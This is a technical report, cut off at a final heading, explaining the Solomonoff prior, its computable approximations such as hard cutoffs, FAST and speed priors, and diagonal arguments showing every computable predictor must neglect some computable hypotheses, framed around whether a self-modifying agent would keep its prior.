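# Computable approximations of the Solomonoff prior: would an agent that uses one choose to keep it?

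## What is the Solomonoff prior, and what would it mean for an agent to keep it?

The Solomonoff prior assigns probabilities to sequences of data before any of the data has arrived. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the observations to come, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Many researchers in algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the programs that produce it, take the prior as an ideal for prediction. No machine can compute it, so anyone who builds a predictor or an agent on Solomonoff's plan has to use a computable substitute. Most substitutes give little or no weight to explanations that take a long time to run. An agent that can rewrite its own program might then keep the substitute, repair it or narrow it further. People have written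 a good deal about the prior and about self-modification, but rather little about how the two relate.

### Programs as hypotheses

A predictor receives bits one at a time and, before each one, gives the probability that it will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference, such as predicting tomorrow's weather or the colour of the next raven, can be put in this form by encoding it as a string. A Bayesian predictor starts with a weight on each hypothesis and adjusts the weights as the bits come in. The difficulty is choosing the starting weights, which Solomonoff derived from a universal machine.

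Such a machine is an idealised computer that reads its input tape in one direction, never erases what it writes on its output tape, and has unlimited working memory. It is universal because every other machine of this kind has a description in bits, and after reading that description the universal machine behaves on the rest of the tape exactly as the other machine would. Ordinary programming languages can do this too, so *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) can use Python for its illustrations. One program is a two-line loop that prints 0 for ever. Another, several lines longer, prints ten zeros and then ones. Both fit an observed run of ten zeros, but the loop gets more weight because it is shorter, so one would expect an eleventh zero.

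The weights have to add up to something finite. If every string of bits counted as a program, there would be 2^l programs of l bits. Giving each one the weight 2^−l would make every length contribute a total of 1, so the sum would be infinite. A prefix-free code avoids this by ensuring that no program is the beginning of another. The weights then never add up to more than 1, a result called Kraft's inequality. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, a list of puzzles on the forum LessWrong, one commenter gives the strings 0, 10 and 110 as a small prefix-free set. The same discussion includes a comparison with English sentences, none of which is the beginning of another because each ends in a full stop.

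The prior is then

M(x) = Σ 2^−l(p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where x is the string of bits so far and l(p) is the length of p in bits. (Once a program has produced x, the sum skips its longer continuations, which would otherwise count twice.) To predict the next bit, divide: the probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x). The formula has a physical reading, which Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, uses as the definition. Feed the universal machine the flips of a fair coin, and M(x) is the probability that its output starts with x. A given program of l bits comes up with probability 2^−l.

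Lang (2025) builds the theory from these coin flips in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. He proves that drawing a random program amounts to first drawing a set of probabilistic laws, with a bias towards laws that have a short description, and then drawing a history from those laws. So a hypothesis may be a program that prints the sequence or one that only assigns probabilities to it.

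The formula does not include running time. Two programs of equal length that both print x contribute equally, even if one takes a microsecond and the other takes longer than the age of the universe. Even a short program can be very slow. Another commenter under Dai's post points to Turing machines with about six internal states, which are tiny programs. Some of them provably halt, but only after a number of steps too large to write down in ordinary notation. In this report, a heavy hypothesis is one whose program needs a great many steps to produce its predictions, however short the program is.

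### A machine with three programs

We can assign a made-up output to each of the three strings above. The resulting machine is far from universal, but the arithmetic is the same as for a universal one. The machine prints nothing when its input starts with 111.

| Program | Code | Output | Starting weight | Share after 0 | Share after 00 | Share after 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 00000000… | 1/2 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 0 |
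| Alternator | 10 | 01010101… | 1/4 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs | 110 | 00110011… | 1/8 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1 |

All three programs print a 0 first, so M(0) is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8, or 7/8. The missing 1/8 is the probability of the input that prints nothing. The real M has a similar shortfall. Some programs print x and then print nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function like this a semimeasure.

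Suppose the first two bits are both 0. After the second bit, Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's share by the probability it gave that bit, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Zeros and Pairs gave the second 0 a probability of 1, and Alternator gave it a probability of 0. That leaves Zeros with 4/7 and Pairs with 1/7, which rescale to 4/5 and 1/5, so the predictor now gives a third 0 probability 4/5. If the third bit is 1 instead, only Pairs remains, and every later prediction is certain and correct.

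The usual score for such a predictor is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, zero if it was 1, and infinite if it was zero. On the sequence 001, the toy predictor's losses are 0.19, 0.49 and 2.32 bits, a total of 3 bits, and it has no loss after that. Pairs on its own would have had no loss from the start. The extra loss from not knowing in advance that Pairs was true is therefore 3 bits, which equals the length of the program for Pairs.

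### What the prior guarantees

That relation holds in general, as an upper limit. Losses add where probabilities multiply, so the total log loss on a string x is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to x as a whole. Let h be any computable hypothesis, with a program of l bits. M(x) is a sum of contributions from all programs, and those that run h contribute at least 2^−l · h(x). The other contributions are never negative. Therefore

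M(x) ≥ 2^−l · h(x), and so −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ h(x) + l.

The domination property means that M's total log loss exceeds that of any computable hypothesis by at most a constant, roughly the length of the hypothesis's program. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, derives this bound in three lines. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves the general version for any Bayesian mixture, where the constant is the negative logarithm of the hypothesis's starting weight. A 1,000-bit hypothesis that predicts perfectly can therefore beat M by at most about 1,000 bits in total, however many observations there are. Lang sets out a second result, for data generated by a computable probability distribution. The expected total of M's prediction errors is then finite, so the error still to come shrinks towards zero.

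The bound derived from M(x) does not depend on how long h takes to run, so M offers the same protection against a slow hypothesis as against a fast one of the same length.

The constant depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth describes a "gruesome" machine on which "ten zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros for ever", so a predictor built on it may expect a 1 after the tenth zero. Young adds that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the bounds arbitrarily large. This dependence is a real objection to the claim that M is the one objective prior. It matters less here, because 2^−l does not depend on running time, whichever machine is used, and one can hold the machine fixed.

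No machine can compute M, because finding M(x) exactly requires knowing, for every program, whether its output ever begins with x. When a program has printed nothing for a billion steps, no general method can determine whether it will ever print another bit. One can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs in parallel and adding 2^−l whenever a program of length l produces x. But as Lang points out, one cannot always know how good the approximation is at any finite stage.

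### From predicting to acting

The standard model of an agent that uses this prior is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with decision theory. At each step, AIXI has a history of its actions and the observations and rewards that followed them. Its hypotheses are programs that take actions as input and output observations and rewards. AIXI weights these programs by length and discards those that contradict the history. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action, takes the first action of the best one, and recalculates after the next observation. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) describes AIXI as formalising an agent that performs optimally across all computable environments.

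AIXI cannot choose whether to keep its prior, because it is not part of the world it acts on. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observe that theoretical models of this type usually give the agent unlimited computing resources and a perfect memory of its whole past. A real agent's memory is part of its environment, and the environment can change it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that an agent that is part of its environment can in principle modify itself if it has something as versatile as arms and fingers to act with. If such an agent also has to pay for its power, it has both a reason to use less computation and the means to change itself so that it does.

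### Stable, coherent and right

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system preserves that property when it has the choice to modify itself. The property might be a goal, a way of making decisions or a prior, and an agent may be stable in one of these and unstable in another. Building a replacement also counts as self-modification. Below, "successor" means whatever program the agent leaves running after it rewrites or replaces itself.

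An agent can approve of a successor like itself and still not be reflectively stable. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough. A satisficer would accept another satisficer as its successor, but it might also accept a maximiser, an agent that always chooses the plan with the best expected result, since that would probably turn out well enough too. Its satisficing is therefore not stable.

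Suppose a shopkeeper refuses cheques because she believes that most of them bounce. Every January she checks whether each of the shop's rules makes her money. The rule against cheques is stable because it passes every time, since by her own figures accepting cheques would lose money. Suppose she also buys the cheapest light bulbs to save money, and works out one January that they burn out so fast that they cost her more over the year. She drops that rule because it fails the standard that led her to adopt it.

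Her beliefs about cheques may also be coherent, which means that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Neth recounts the classic argument for coherence, known as the Dutch book argument. Someone whose degrees of belief break those laws will accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The shopkeeper avoids this as long as the probabilities she gives to "bounces" and "clears" add up to one. M itself is not coherent, because probability is lost when programs stop producing output, but Neth describes how to rescale it so that it is.

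Her estimate may be wrong. Perhaps one cheque in two hundred bounces in her town. Neither her yearly review nor her arithmetic would reveal this, because she uses her own estimate in the review and the arithmetic only lets her check that her estimates are consistent with each other. Sterkenburg describes a similar view as the prevailing one among Bayesian philosophers. On this view, rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and proper updating but doesn't constrain the prior. A prior is right, in the sense needed here, when it gives a decent weight to the hypothesis that generates the data. The evidence for that is a low log loss on what actually happens.

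People do confuse these ideas, especially stability and rightness. Arbital's *Reflective stability* lists as a possible confusion the idea that a stable agent must be a good one. Its counterexample is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine would build successors that also want only paperclips, so its goal is stable. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the general pattern, in which agents with incompatible properties each want to keep their own and would rewrite themselves only in ways that preserve it. The definition covers any property, so it would include priors if they behave this way. Two agents with incompatible priors could then each choose to keep their own, and their choices would be no evidence about which of them predicts better. LessWrong's entry on the *reflective degree of freedom* describes a fault of this kind as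 one that "is not self-correcting".

Conversely, an agent can be perfectly coherent and have a good prior, yet still judge that it would do better to switch to a different predictor, for instance because the current one takes time and energy that the agent could use for something else.

### Lock-out

The shopkeeper can accept one cheque as an experiment, but some exclusions can't be tested this way, as the toy machine shows. Suppose Pairs needs a year of computing for each bit it prints, while Zeros and Alternator need a second. The weights in the table stay the same, because they depend only on program length. But an owner who pays for the electricity might remove Pairs from the list before the first bit arrives. If the first three bits are then 001, the second rules out Alternator and the third rules out Zeros, so the predictor has given probability zero to what happened. A sensible designer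 would add a fallback so that the system can carry on, but this would not bring Pairs back. Bayes's rule multiplies a program's old share by a new probability, so the share of Pairs would stay at zero however long the pattern 0011 repeated.

This is lock-out, the exclusion of a hypothesis so that no later evidence can restore it. A low weight does not lock a hypothesis out because, as a commenter under Dai's post notes, a thousand bits of improbability need only a thousand bits of data to offset them. Discarding a deterministic hypothesis after the data has contradicted it, as happened to Alternator, does no harm either. Lock-out is a danger when the agent removes a hypothesis that the data has not contradicted, which M never does. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* notes that every hypothesis consistent with the observations keeps positive weight in the prior, in line with Epicurus's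 maxim never to throw away a theory that fits.

No agent can compute M, so the question of how much computing time it uses does not arise. Every actual agent uses computing time for each step of every program it runs, and its designers will have limited that time somehow, perhaps with a hard cutoff or with a speed prior, which gives slow programs less weight without excluding them. An agent able to rewrite itself could go further and create a successor that never runs a computationally heavy hypothesis again and has no code for readmitting one. This would save computing time immediately. But if one of the discarded hypotheses were true, the successor could go on mispredicting for as long as it ran, because it would have no way to use the evidence for that hypothesis. The definition of M does not settle whether an agent would make that trade by its own standards.

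## How can the prior be approximated, and what does each method do to slow programs?

In the example above, an owner removed Pairs from the list by hand. More often, the designer's method of approximating M is what excludes a program, and methods vary widely in how they treat slow programs.

### Hard cutoffs

The crudest method is a hard cutoff. The designer fixes a maximum length L and a maximum running time T, runs every program of up to L bits for T steps, and adds 2^−l for each program of length l whose output by then begins with the data x. Every other program gets zero, even one that would have printed x one step later. This takes roughly 2^L × T steps, so each extra bit of length doubles the work. With L at 25 bits and T at 2^30 steps (about a billion), the total is 2^55 steps, which would take more than a year at a billion steps a second.

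Hutter's agent AIXItl applies the same idea to acting. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, describe it as AIXI with a bound t on running time and a bound l on program length. A program that needs more than t steps does not affect the agent's choices, however well it would have predicted the agent's observations.

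A predictor with a cutoff keeps M's bound on log loss only for programs within the limits.

A fixed time limit T on the whole run would eventually exclude every program, because printing n bits takes at least n steps. A usable limit has to apply to each observation separately or grow with the data. Catt and Hutter give an algorithm with a growing limit, which computes a truncated form of the speed prior (defined below). For n bits of data, it tries all 2^n inputs of n bits in n² rounds. By their count, round i takes i steps per input, so the total is on the order of n⁴ · 2^n steps. For 30 bits, that is already about ten days at a billion steps a second. They also say they have no way to guarantee convergence to the full speed prior.

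A time limit that grows with the data excludes some slow programs only temporarily. Suppose the limit is n² steps for n bits of data. A program that needs a million steps per bit exceeds the limit until the millionth bit and is within it from then on, so a predictor that has kept all its data can give the program its full weight at that point. A program that needs n³ steps is excluded permanently.

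In 1989, Vladimir Vovk published a predictor whose limits on hypotheses grow with n. The designer chooses two limits in advance: a polynomial limit (such as n² or n⁵) on the time a hypothesis may take to yield its probabilities, and a logarithmic limit on how much of its program it may read. Vovk proved that one predictor succeeds on every hypothesis within both limits and itself runs in polynomial time. But for many larger polynomials, it fails on hypotheses that need the extra time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), who contrast Vovk's predictor with their own in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, regard the initial choice of limits as arbitrary.

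### Running every program in turn

A designer can avoid choosing a limit by letting the machine run all programs side by side without end, keeping a running total for x that rises towards M(x). Since there are infinitely many programs, the machine needs a schedule. One schedule, FAST, works in phases. In phase i, the machine runs every program of length l, up to i bits, for 2^(i−l) steps. A 10-bit program gets 4 steps in phase 12 and 8 steps in phase 13, while an 11-bit program gets half as many. An l-bit program that needs t steps to print x therefore first succeeds in phase l + log₂ t, rounded up. FAST modifies Levin search, a 1973 method for finding an input on which a given function yields a given value.

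Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that such a schedule produces every computable sequence as quickly as the fastest program for it would by itself, up to a factor that does not depend on the sequence's length. That factor can be enormous, because under FAST a program of l bits gets less than one in every 2^l of the machine's steps.

In the toy machine, a slow program doesn't affect the estimate until it has printed the data. Suppose the data is 00, Zeros takes a second per bit, and Pairs takes a year per bit. Within seconds, the running totals for 00 and 000 are both 1/2, so the estimated probability of another 0 is 1. After two years of its own running time, Pairs has printed 00, which adds 1/8 to the total for 00 and lowers the estimate to 4/5. After another year of running, Pairs prints a 1, which raises the total for 001 from 0 to 1/8 and the estimated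 probability of a 1 from 0 to 1/5. Predictions can rise or fall even though the totals never decrease, because each prediction is a ratio of two totals.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) classifies functions by how a program can approximate them. A function is computable if a program can work out its value to any chosen accuracy and then stop. M(x) is only lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach its value from below. A predictor needs the conditional probability M(x1)/M(x), which no program can approach solely from below or solely from above. This conditional is only limit computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right value but may rise and fall on the way. The version of M rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one is also limit computable.

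An ordinary machine cannot approximate anything beyond this level without an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as whether a given program ever halts. A small change to M can put it beyond this level. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) remove from the sum the programs that print only finitely many bits, and prove that, on at least one universal machine, no computable series of guesses converges to the result.

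AIXI must also choose the best action, which is difficult when two actions have exactly the same expected reward. Approximations of the two values can keep getting closer without ever establishing that the values are equal. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine it uses, and that it lies at most one level above the limit computable functions. The abstract of their 2017 paper also states that AIXI is not limit computable, but the theorem strong enough to show this concerns the optimal agent for one specially built environment, and their results for AIXI itself are weaker. They also show that a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a small fixed margin of the best is limit computable, because ties no longer matter.

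That M "can be approximated" therefore means that some program's guesses eventually converge to it, with no general way to tell when they are close. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, use the word more loosely when they claim that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior. They treat the model's training loss as the length of a compressed code for the text, and they build the trained weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of any program.

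An agent usually has to act before the guesses have settled. If it interrupts the schedule at a deadline, programs that have not yet printed x do not affect that decision, just as under a cutoff. The agent has not discarded them, though, and they may enter the total later, depending on how fast the data arrives. Suppose a new bit comes in every day and Pairs still needs a year to print each one. After ten years the agent has about 3,650 bits, and Pairs has printed at most ten. It cannot join the total until it has printed all the data, and it falls further behind every day. A program can evidently drop out of every decision the agent makes even though no rule excludes it. This does not arise in Leike and Hutter's analysis because they set no deadlines.

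### Speed priors

A speed prior makes a program's weight depend on its running time. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M assigns high probability to some data that is extremely hard to compute. In the earlier *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he started from the postulate that the total prior probability of all data that cannot be computed within time t should be 1/t. He motivated this by supposing that whoever computes our universe has limited resources.

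Schmidhuber built his prior on the phases of FAST:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^−i · 2^−l(p), summed over the phases i and the programs p that print x in phase i.

A program that succeeds in one phase succeeds in every later phase as well. Its contributions halve each time, so together they come to twice the first one. The first success comes in phase i ≈ l + log₂ t, which makes 2^−i roughly 2^−l/t. Multiplying by the remaining 2^−l shows that a program's weight is, up to a constant factor, 2^−2l/t. So Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice and running time once. Filan and colleagues, who prove this equivalence, propose a variant that counts each once:

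S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−l(p) / t(p, x), summed over the programs p that print x,

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. The subscript refers to Kt complexity, a measure that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time and takes the smallest total.

They show that S_Kt shares two properties with Schmidhuber's prior. First, the data that no program can print within t steps has a combined probability of at most 1/t, much as his postulate requires. Second, if some program prints the first n bits in f(n) steps, then the combined share of all programs that need g(n) steps or more shrinks to zero, for any g that grows faster than f. The slower programs' share is small only relative to that of the faster program, so if the faster program predicts the next bit incorrectly, it drops out and its share is divided among the slower programs that predicted the bit correctly.

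### Three programs under each method

Suppose three programs, Slow, Medium and Long, have all printed the data so far. The cutoff in the table allows programs of up to 25 bits and 2^30 steps. The last column leaves out a factor of two common to every program.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps to print the data | Weight in M | Weight with the cutoff | First success in FAST | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
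|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 2^40 | 2^−10 | 0 | phase 50 | 2^−50 | 2^−60 |
| Medium | 20 | 2^10 | 2^−20 | 2^−20 | phase 30 | 2^−30 | 2^−50 |
| Long | 30 | 2^8 | 2^−30 | 0 | phase 38 | 2^−38 | 2^−68 |

M gives Slow about a thousand times as much weight as Medium. S_Kt gives Medium about a million times as much weight as Slow, because it penalises Slow's running time by 40 bits and Medium's by only 10. The two speed priors rank Slow and Long differently. S_Kt ranks Long above Slow, but Schmidhuber's prior counts Long's 30 bits of length twice and ranks it last.

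FAST gives each program the same weight as M does, but adds it later. Filan and colleagues calculate that the first k phases take 2^(k+1) · (k − 1) + 2 steps in all. At a billion steps a second, a machine finishes phase 30 in about a minute, phase 38 in under six hours, and phase 50 in three and a half years. Run by itself, Slow would have printed the data in 18 minutes. If these three were the only programs that fit, the running total would stay at about a thousandth of M(x) for most of the three and a half years, with no sign that anything was missing.

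Dividing a program's weight by t costs log₂ t bits. S_Kt(x) is a sum that includes the term 2^−l/t, so the total log loss on x satisfies

−log₂ S_Kt(x) ≤ l + log₂ t.

For Slow, the right-hand side is 50 bits, compared with 10 in M's bound. Evidence can make up the difference, whereas the cutoff excludes Slow whatever the evidence. Suppose that Slow goes on to predict every bit correctly and with certainty, while Medium gives each bit probability 1/2. Each new bit then doubles the odds of Slow relative to Medium. If the data is already so long that the new bits hardly add to Slow's running time, the two are equally probable after 20 bits, and Slow is about a million times more probable after 40.

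A hypothesis may also have more than one program. If a 25-bit program makes the same predictions as Slow in 2^12 steps, it adds a separate term of 2^−37 to S_Kt, which lowers the bound for that hypothesis from 50 bits to 37. The cutoff would also admit this program. Catt and Hutter describe Hutter search, which looks for such replacements. It divides its time among proving that other programs are equivalent to a given one, computing how long they would take, and running the one with the best time bound.

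### What dividing by time does to prediction

Filan and colleagues score a predictor by a loss between 0 and 1 on each bit, for example 1 for every wrong guess. They compare it with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities, μ. Suppose that a polynomial-time calculation gives μ up to a constant factor. Over n bits, the expected extra loss of a predictor based on S_Kt is then at most

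2D + 2√(L · D),

where L is the informed predictor's own expected loss and D grows no faster than a multiple of log n. On a deterministic sequence L is zero, so the number of errors is at most a multiple of log n. In a noisy environment L may be as large as n, and the bound is then of the order of √(n log n). For a million bits that is about 4,500, before a constant that depends on μ. For M, D stays below a constant for every computable μ, however slow.

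The proof uses a decoder that turns random input bits into a sequence with the probabilities μ. The shortest input that makes it print x has about −log₂ μ(x) bits, and the decoder runs in polynomial time. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial, which limits the extra loss to a multiple of log n. For S_Fast, the same argument yields μ(x)² instead of μ(x), because S_Fast counts program length twice. For n fair coin flips, μ(x) is 2^−n and its square is 2^−2n, so the bound allows n bits of extra loss and is useless. Filan and colleagues prove the logarithmic bound for S_Fast on deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time. They leave the question open for random data but suspect that the bound fails.

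All of this assumes polynomial time, and some such restriction is necessary. The penalty in S_Kt depends on the total running time so far, so it grows as the data gets longer. A program that takes a year over each bit, at a billion steps a second, has a penalty of about 55 + log₂ n bits after n observations. That is 65 bits after a thousand observations and 75 after a million, which is small for a hypothesis that predicts well. A program that takes n³ steps has a penalty of about 60 bits after a million observations.

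A program whose running time quadruples with every bit loses its share of the weight even if all its predictions are correct. After n bits its penalty is 2n bits, but each correct prediction of a binary observation improves its odds against guessing by at most one bit. Programs that contain a copy of the data and then guess what comes next need only about one more bit of length per observation, and little time, so they soon outweigh the true program and its share tends to zero. This is not a hard cutoff, since the true program's weight is always positive, but more data of the same kind would never bring it back. Filan and colleagues note in a footnote that if the penalty factor can grow exponentially, domination is too weak to ensure good prediction, because a predictor that treats all data as coin flips also satisfies it.

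### What a speed prior costs to compute

Both speed priors are computable, meaning that a program can approximate them to any chosen relative accuracy and then stop. Filan and colleagues prove that this takes at most exponential time in n for S_Fast and at most doubly exponential time for S_Kt. They also prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time, using an argument similar to one that applies to every computable predictor.

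The gap between the two comes from the long programs that the calculation has not reached. After k phases of FAST, the terms still missing from S_Fast add up to at most 2^−k. For S_Kt, the missing terms might add up to nearly 1/k, because there could be as many as 2^(k+1) quick programs of k + 1 bits. Suppose the true value is 2^−20 and we want to find at least half of it. The procedure in the proof needs 22 phases for S_Fast, or about 176 million steps. For S_Kt it needs about four million phases and more than 2^(4,000,000) steps. These are upper bounds, and Filan and colleagues say they do not know how to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

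The time needed to compute S_Fast also depends on the data. If some program prints the sequence in polynomial time, S_Fast can also be computed in polynomial time along that sequence, while the proved bound for S_Kt is still exponential. A quick program that fits the data makes S_Fast(x) large, so the calculation can stop before it reaches slower programs whose terms are too small to matter. When only slow programs fit, S_Fast(x) is smaller and the calculation has to continue into later phases. If an owner sets a fixed compute limit for each prediction, this prevents the longer calculation and gives the speed prior a hard cutoff after all.

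## Must every computable approximation leave out some computable hypotheses?

Each method above either leaves out some programs or lets their weight dwindle, and an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows that no computable method can avoid both. He aimed it at the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly past observations support a prediction. As Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required such a formula to eventually detect any computable pattern and to be computable by a machine, and he proved that no formula meets both conditions.

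### A sequence that defeats a given predictor

The proof constructs an infinite sequence of bits from any computable predictor. The first bit is whichever one the predictor gives the lower probability before any data has arrived, or 0 if the two are equal. Each later bit follows the same rule, using the predictor's probabilities given the bits so far. A program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable. Neth calls it the predictor's diagonal sequence.

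Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n bits, k of which are 1s, the rule assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Bit the recipe adds | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |

The recipe keeps alternating between 0 and 1, because Laplace's rule counts the 1s and ignores their order. So the diagonal sequence for Laplace's rule is the output of Alternator, which had a two-bit program on the toy machine. After 100 bits, Laplace's rule has lost about 103 bits, while the toy machine's version of M has lost 2.

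For any predictor, the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the lower one is at most 1/2 and costs at least 1 bit. After n observations the total log loss is at least n bits, which means that the predictor gave the string a probability of 2^−n or less. Now suppose that the predictor is a weighted sum of hypotheses, and that the program for the diagonal sequence is one of them, with a fixed weight w. That program gives the string probability 1, so the whole sum is at least w. If w is 2^−100, this contradicts the upper limit as soon as n reaches 101. Any other positive w leads to the same contradiction later on, so w must be zero. (Some predictors deliver their probabilities only to within a margin of error. The recipe can demand a smaller margin at each bit, and the total loss then falls short of n by less than one bit.)

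Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves a version of this result for predictors that name a single bit instead of giving probabilities. Such a predictor is wrong about every bit of its diagonal sequence. Legg adds that randomising the predictor does not fundamentally avoid the problem, because the procedure that generates the sequence can estimate how often the predictor would name each bit and then output the less frequent one. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008), in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models*, likewise see no hope for an implementable algorithm that can learn all computable data.

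The speed prior S_Kt is computable and never sets a fitting program's weight to zero, but it still never learns to predict its own diagonal sequence. The weight it gives a program falls as the program's running time grows. If an l-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in t steps, the prior's log loss on those bits is at most l + log₂ t, the bound given earlier. On the diagonal sequence the loss is at least about n bits, so any l-bit program that prints it must take roughly 2^(n−l) steps or more. A 1,000-bit program would need about 2^100 steps by the 1,100th observation.

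### Counting the steps

Neth's and Sterkenburg's versions of the proof contain no running times, but they are easy to add. To print n bits, the recipe runs the predictor once at each position. If a prediction after k bits takes k² steps, the first 1,000 bits take about 333 million steps. The predictor would take the same number of steps to predict those bits. The recipe therefore takes slightly more steps than the predictor it defeats, because it also has to compare probabilities and write down the result.

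A faster program may print the same sequence, as Alternator does for Laplace's rule, so a crude predictor can miss hypotheses that take much less work to run than it does. Now suppose a better predictor gives a fixed positive weight to every program within some limit on length and running time. No program within the limit can print this predictor's diagonal sequence, because the predictor's loss on that sequence would then stop growing. The recipe does print the sequence, so it must exceed the limit. Since the recipe takes hardly more work than the predictor, the predictor must itself be near the limit or beyond it. This is why Vovk's predictor, which covers every hypothesis within a chosen polynomial time limit, needs a larger polynomial for its own running time.

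Legg's theorems concern program length, but he notes that they also apply to computing time per symbol or to memory, because flipping one bit takes few resources by any reasonable measure.

The recipe may well break both limits when they are small, but once L is large enough, only its running time excludes it. A cutoff predictor consists of a routine that runs other programs, plus the numbers L and T, and writing down L takes only about log₂ L bits, so the recipe fits easily within a large L. M would give such a program a reasonable weight. If the recipe is 5,000 bits long, then after a million observations of the diagonal sequence, M has lost at most about 5,000 bits and the cutoff predictor has lost at least a million.

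Which programs count as "heavy" therefore depends on the agent. Under the earlier cutoff of 25 bits and 2^30 steps, with the time limit now applied to each observation, the predictor spends about 2^55 steps on each prediction. The recipe needs as many steps for each bit of the diagonal sequence, which is about 33 million times the limit. If the owner buys a machine a million times faster, she can raise the limit to about 2^50 steps without waiting longer. The predictor then covers many programs that were too heavy before, but its new diagonal sequence takes about 2^75 steps per bit, again 33 million times the limit.

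None of this identifies a program that every computable predictor must exclude. Legg points out that for any computable sequence, some predictor gets it right by running the program that generates it. He also shows how one predictor could cover every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, however slow the programs are, if its designer supplies h, the number of those programs that never stop printing. In each round the predictor runs all the programs in parallel, waits until h of them have printed far enough, and predicts with one that fits the data. After enough rounds, only programs that predict the sequence correctly are left.

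This predictor would keep every heavy hypothesis up to the chosen length, but an agent with a deadline could not use it, because each prediction has to wait for the slowest of the h programs. There is also no general method for computing h. Legg proves that any predictor with this coverage must be at least about n bits long. Beyond some n, which he estimates to be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, mathematicians could not prove that any particular predictor has this coverage.

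### Why M escapes

Nobody can carry out the recipe on M, because each bit depends on which of two values of M is smaller, and no program can determine this at every step. M's diagonal sequence exists, but it is not computable, so none of the programs in M's sum prints it and M's guarantee does not apply to it.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg explains how M avoids this problem by comparing it with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each of which always returns a value. The function g(i) = f_i(i) + 1 would then be computable but differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. If the list may also include programs that sometimes run forever, there is no contradiction, because f_i(i) may have no value, and then neither does g(i). M's sum likewise includes programs that print a few bits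 and then nothing more.

A program can approach the values M(x) from below, but not M's predictions. To prove this, Sterkenburg supposes that a program could approach the predictions from below and uses it to build a sequence. The construction tries longer and longer runs of 1s until the program confirms that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then adds a 0 and repeats. Each search succeeds because an endless run of 1s is a computable continuation, so M's probability for another 1 would approach 1. But the finished sequence is also computable, and M keeps assigning probability above 1/2 to a 1 just before a 0 arrives. This contradicts the guarantee that M's predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence.

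Anyone who approximates M through a series of improving guesses must decide when to stop and issue a prediction. Sterkenburg argues that if the stopping rule is computable, the guesses and the rule together make a computable predictor, and the diagonal argument applies. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it mechanically, so the approximations do not make M usable. An agent that runs FAST until a deadline has a computable stopping rule, so the diagonal argument applies to it.

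Putnam thought that a different kind of method could meet both of his conditions. Scientists would propose hypotheses over time, and the method would always predict with the earliest proposal that fits the data. It would eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposed. Sterkenburg (2018) objects that the stream of proposals then works as an oracle. If a program generates the proposals, the program and the method together form one computable predictor, which has its own diagonal sequence. If the proposals come from an uncomputable source, a Bayesian predictor could use that source just as well. An agent that finds new hypotheses by computation will therefore still leave out some computable ones, even if it keeps adding to its list.

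### Neth's dilemma

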